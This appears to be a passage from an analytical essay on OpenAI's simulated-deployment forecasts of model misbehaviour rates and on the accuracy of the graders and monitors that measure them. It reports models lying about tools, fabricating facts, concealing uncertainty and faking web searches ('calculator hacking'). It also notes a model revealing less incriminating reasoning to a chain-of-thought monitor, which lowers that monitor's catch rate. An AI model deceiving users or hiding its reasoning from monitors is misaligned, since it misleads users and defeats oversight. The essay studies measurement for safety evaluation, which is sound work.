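4. Run a grader with fixed instructions for each known kind. The share of replies it flags is the forecast.
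5. After release, run the same graders on real conversations with the new model.

The data came from about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations with the reasoning versions of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 between August 2025 and March 2026. The data exclude business customers, coding agents, conversations with attachments, and users who don't let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. Of the 20 categories, 11 cover disallowed content, such as harassment and extremist propaganda. Most of the others cover dishonest or evasive behaviour, such as inventing a tool's output.

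Only the GPT-5.4 forecasts were blind. Williams and colleagues registered them before the release and revised them afterwards with an improved simulation, but froze them before looking at the production data. They simulated the earlier releases retrospectively.

### Results for four releases

Across the three model changes, the measured rate of a disallowed-content category changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases. The simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12. OpenAI's usual tests, which reuse prompts that have caused misbehaviour before, did so in 7. Three of the tests' six misses were for extremism, where they found no failures in any release and so predicted no change. Excluding extremism, the simulation was right in 9 of 10 cases and the usual tests in 7.

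A developer can't know before a release which rates will change by that much. Across all 27 cases, including those with small changes, the simulation was right in 20 and the tests were right in 16.

Forecast and measured rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, and OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of 1.5-fold. But the correlation is high largely because some categories are always more common than others. For GPT-5.4 alone, the published rates give a correlation of 0.88 between the simulation's forecasts and the measured rates, and 0.87 when GPT-5.2's rates are used as the forecast instead.

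The main registered test compared the simulation with that simple forecast, and the simulation did no better overall (p = 0.66). It was more accurate in 11 of 20 categories. The table shows some of the largest successes and failures, in flagged replies per 100,000.

| Category | GPT-5.2, measured | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
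| Concealed uncertainty | 244.0 | 339.0 | 246.8 |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The test gave the most weight to common categories. Fabricated facts counted against the simulation about as much as lying about tools counted in its favour. Without fabricated facts, the average would have favoured the simulation. Williams and colleagues first entered GPT-5.2's rate for fabricated facts as 74 by mistake, and correcting it to 267.7 raised the p-value from 0.20 to 0.66.

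The forecast for calculator hacking, in which the model does arithmetic with its browser tool while behaving as if it had run a web search, was 21 times too low. To find the cause of such errors, the researchers had GPT-5.4 answer its own users' messages again in the simulation, so that any differences from its real replies came from the simulated environment rather than changes in what users asked. The environment caused most of the largest errors, and without its effect the largest would have been about 2.5-fold. Because the same graders measured every rate, this breakdown can't show how much error the graders added.

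OpenAI has since changed its forecasting method. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) compares simulations of GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 on the same conversations, so that errors common to both cancel. When OpenAI compared the GPT-5.5 simulation with real GPT-5.5 traffic, the median error was 1.2-fold for disallowed content and 1.5-fold for misaligned behaviour. However, it could not fairly check its earlier forecasts for GPT-5.5, because the simulation had changed too much since it made them.

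### The same grader on both sides

GPT-5 Thinking graded both the simulated and the real replies. The "realised" rate is therefore the share of real replies that the grader flagged, and a close match shows that the simulation predicted the grader's output. If the grader has the same sensitivity s and false-positive rate f in both settings, then

forecast = f + (s − f) × true rate in the simulation

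realised rate = f + (s − f) × true rate after release

Suppose a model misbehaves in 1 of 100,000 simulated replies but in 10 of 100,000 real ones. The grader catches 80% of the misbehaviour and wrongly flags 5 harmless replies per 100,000. The measured rates are then 5.8 (0.8 + 5) and 13 (8 + 5) per 100,000, so a tenfold error looks like a 2.2-fold error.

The false positives cause this, because they add the same amount to both rates. With missed cases but no false positives, the measured rates would be 0.8 and 8, which still differ tenfold.

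Shared false positives can also inflate a correlation across categories. If three kinds of misbehaviour never occurred, but graders wrongly flagged them in 2, 20 and 200 replies per 100,000, forecasts and realised rates would still agree perfectly, apart from sampling error.

False positives can distort measured rates most in rare categories. For GPT-5.4, the measured rate of extremism was 4.6 per 100,000. Even a very accurate grader, one that wrongly flags only 1 in 20,000 harmless replies (5 per 100,000), would produce enough false positives to explain every one of those flags.

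### What a fixed grader can still show

The rate measured by an imperfect grader still rises whenever the true rate does, provided that the grader's error rates stay the same and it flags harmful replies more often than harmless ones. Constant false positives also make relative changes in the true rate look smaller than they are.

For lying about tools, the grader's false-positive rate on GPT-5.2 cannot exceed the measured 65 per 100,000, apart from sampling error. If the false-positive rate was no higher on GPT-5.4, at least 142 of that model's 207 flags per 100,000 were correct. If sensitivity was also the same, the true rate rose at least 3.2-fold. The simulation predicted this rise from conversations with a model that had lied about tools much less, which is a success even if the grader is mediocre.

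Williams and colleagues acknowledge that their rates come from fixed measurement procedures "which have been validated but may be imperfect". OpenAI is similarly careful in the GPT-5.6 card, which forecasts that about 8.6 in 100,000 replies "would be graded as violating our harassment policy".

The argument for a fixed grader depends on its error rates staying stable, but they can change when the model changes. For misaligned behaviour, the graders read the model's chain of thought, and some models reveal more there than others. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a simulation on 54,218 coding tasks from OpenAI staff. The monitor raised 73 severe flags for GPT-5.6 Sol and 34 for GPT-6 Astra, a fall of 53%. But the card also reports that Astra is less likely to include incriminating information in its chain of thought.

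If the monitor caught 80% of Sol's severe misbehaviour but only 40% of Astra's, and raised no false alarms, the true numbers would be 91 for Sol and 85 for Astra. Those percentages are hypothetical, and the monitor may miss less in practice. OpenAI expects that a monitor could recognise many highly destructive actions without reading the model's reasoning. Comparing the two models still requires a separate estimate of the monitor's sensitivity for each.

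### Evidence on the graders' accuracy

Williams and colleagues report no sensitivity, false-positive rate or precision for any of the 20 graders in the main text or appendices. They write that they reused graders validated for earlier system cards, and cite the GPT-5 system card. The accuracy figures from that card discussed earlier are only for its deception monitor.

OpenAI's later GPT-5.6 card warns that labels may have limited precision, especially for rare behaviours, and that the judge for fabricated facts is known to be less precise. Fabricated facts was the most frequently flagged category for GPT-5.4 and the one that counted most against the simulation, so the main test depended heavily on one of the less reliable graders. In the coding simulations, the monitor's highest severity level is for actions that seem to be part of a broader misaligned plan. According to the Astra card,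 only false positives and artificial tests of the monitor have ever triggered that level.

OpenAI could measure precision with a modest amount of human review. At the measured rates, 700,000 GPT-5.4 conversations would contain about 440 harassment flags and about 30 extremism flags. Reviewers could check 100 flagged replies per category, or all of them where there are fewer, and do the same for the simulated replies. This would show what share of flags were wrong and whether precision differed between simulation and real use. Estimating how much the graders miss would take far more labels.

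### A calibration fitted to three releases

OpenAI's usual tests measure how often a model fails on deliberately difficult prompts, which is much more often than in ordinary use. To turn the test results into forecasts, Williams and colleagues fitted a line for each of nine categories:

log(production rate) = α × log(test failure rate) + β

This is the first step of a regression calibration. The test result is the error-prone measurement, the production rate is the reference value, and the fitted line gives the expected log rate for a new test result. But the labelled sample has only three releases (GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2). A line has two coefficients, so each fit has only one residual degree of freedom.

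For sexual content, the three models failed 5.4%, 6.6% and 3.9% of the tests, and their production rates were 69.4, 53.0 and 88.7 per 100,000. The fitted slope is about −0.96, so the formula predicted lower production rates for models that failed more tests. GPT-5.4 failed 6.7% of the tests, which gave a forecast of 53.9 per 100,000, compared with a measured rate of 110.2.

The forecasts for two other categories had different problems. None of the three earlier models failed an extremism test, so the data could not determine the slope of the line. The forecast was 0.1 per 100,000, and the measured rate was 4.6. GPT-5.4 passed every test for non-violent wrongdoing, which no earlier model had done, so the forecast had to extrapolate beyond the earlier data. It was 0.7 per 100,000, and the measured rate was 11.4.

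The simulation beat these forecasts in six of the nine categories (p = 0.047). Williams and colleagues advise against treating this as confirmatory, because they corrected an error in the fitted forecasts after seeing the results. The forecasts were also just lines fitted to three points, so beating them is weak evidence that the simulation is accurate.

A slope shared by all nine categories would use 27 data points instead of three, but it would assume that test results relate to production rates in the same way for each category. Even with more data, the calibration would still predict the share of replies that the grader flags. To forecast true harm, OpenAI would need production rates corrected with human labels.

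### Repeating the forecasts with public conversations

Outside researchers can't replay private ChatGPT conversations, so OpenAI also tested forecasts based on WildChat, a public dataset from 2023 and 2024. Its contributors received free access to chatbots and agreed to the release of their conversations. Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 write new replies in 100,000 of these conversations. The resulting forecasts had an average error of 2.44-fold, compared with 1.75-fold for forecasts based on recent ChatGPT conversations.

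In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) extended the test to five models and 19 categories. The forecasts had a correlation of 0.65 with the measured rates, and 95% were within a factor of about 11 of them. The errors were about 37 times larger in the six categories most closely connected to agents' work than in the others. Sheahan and Carroll point out that WildChat is mostly short chats, with little of the tool use and multi-step work that those categories involve.

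GPT-5 Thinking again graded both sides, but in one variation it could not see the chains of thought in the new WildChat replies, which an outside auditor could not see either. The average error for misaligned behaviour rose from 3.6-fold to 4.0-fold, but the error for concealed uncertainty roughly tripled. An auditor who compares rates from their own grader with OpenAI's published rates could therefore find a large difference in one category mainly because the graders differ.

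Sheahan and Carroll also compared 15 models from four companies on 10,000 WildChat prompts, using an OpenAI model to judge whether each reply contained any misaligned behaviour. For the 11 models they could compare, their ranking had a rank correlation of 0.97 with one from Petri, Anthropic's tool for testing models in artificial conversations. Replacing the judge with o3, another OpenAI model, left the order of the 15 models almost unchanged.

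This is better evidence than agreement between two rates from one grader, because Petri uses different conversations and a different scoring procedure. Sheahan and Carroll caution that both rankings may partly reflect general model quality, and that an OpenAI judge may favour OpenAI's models. Matching rankings also don't show that the rates are correct, because a judge that flagged ten times too many replies from every model would still put the models in the same order.
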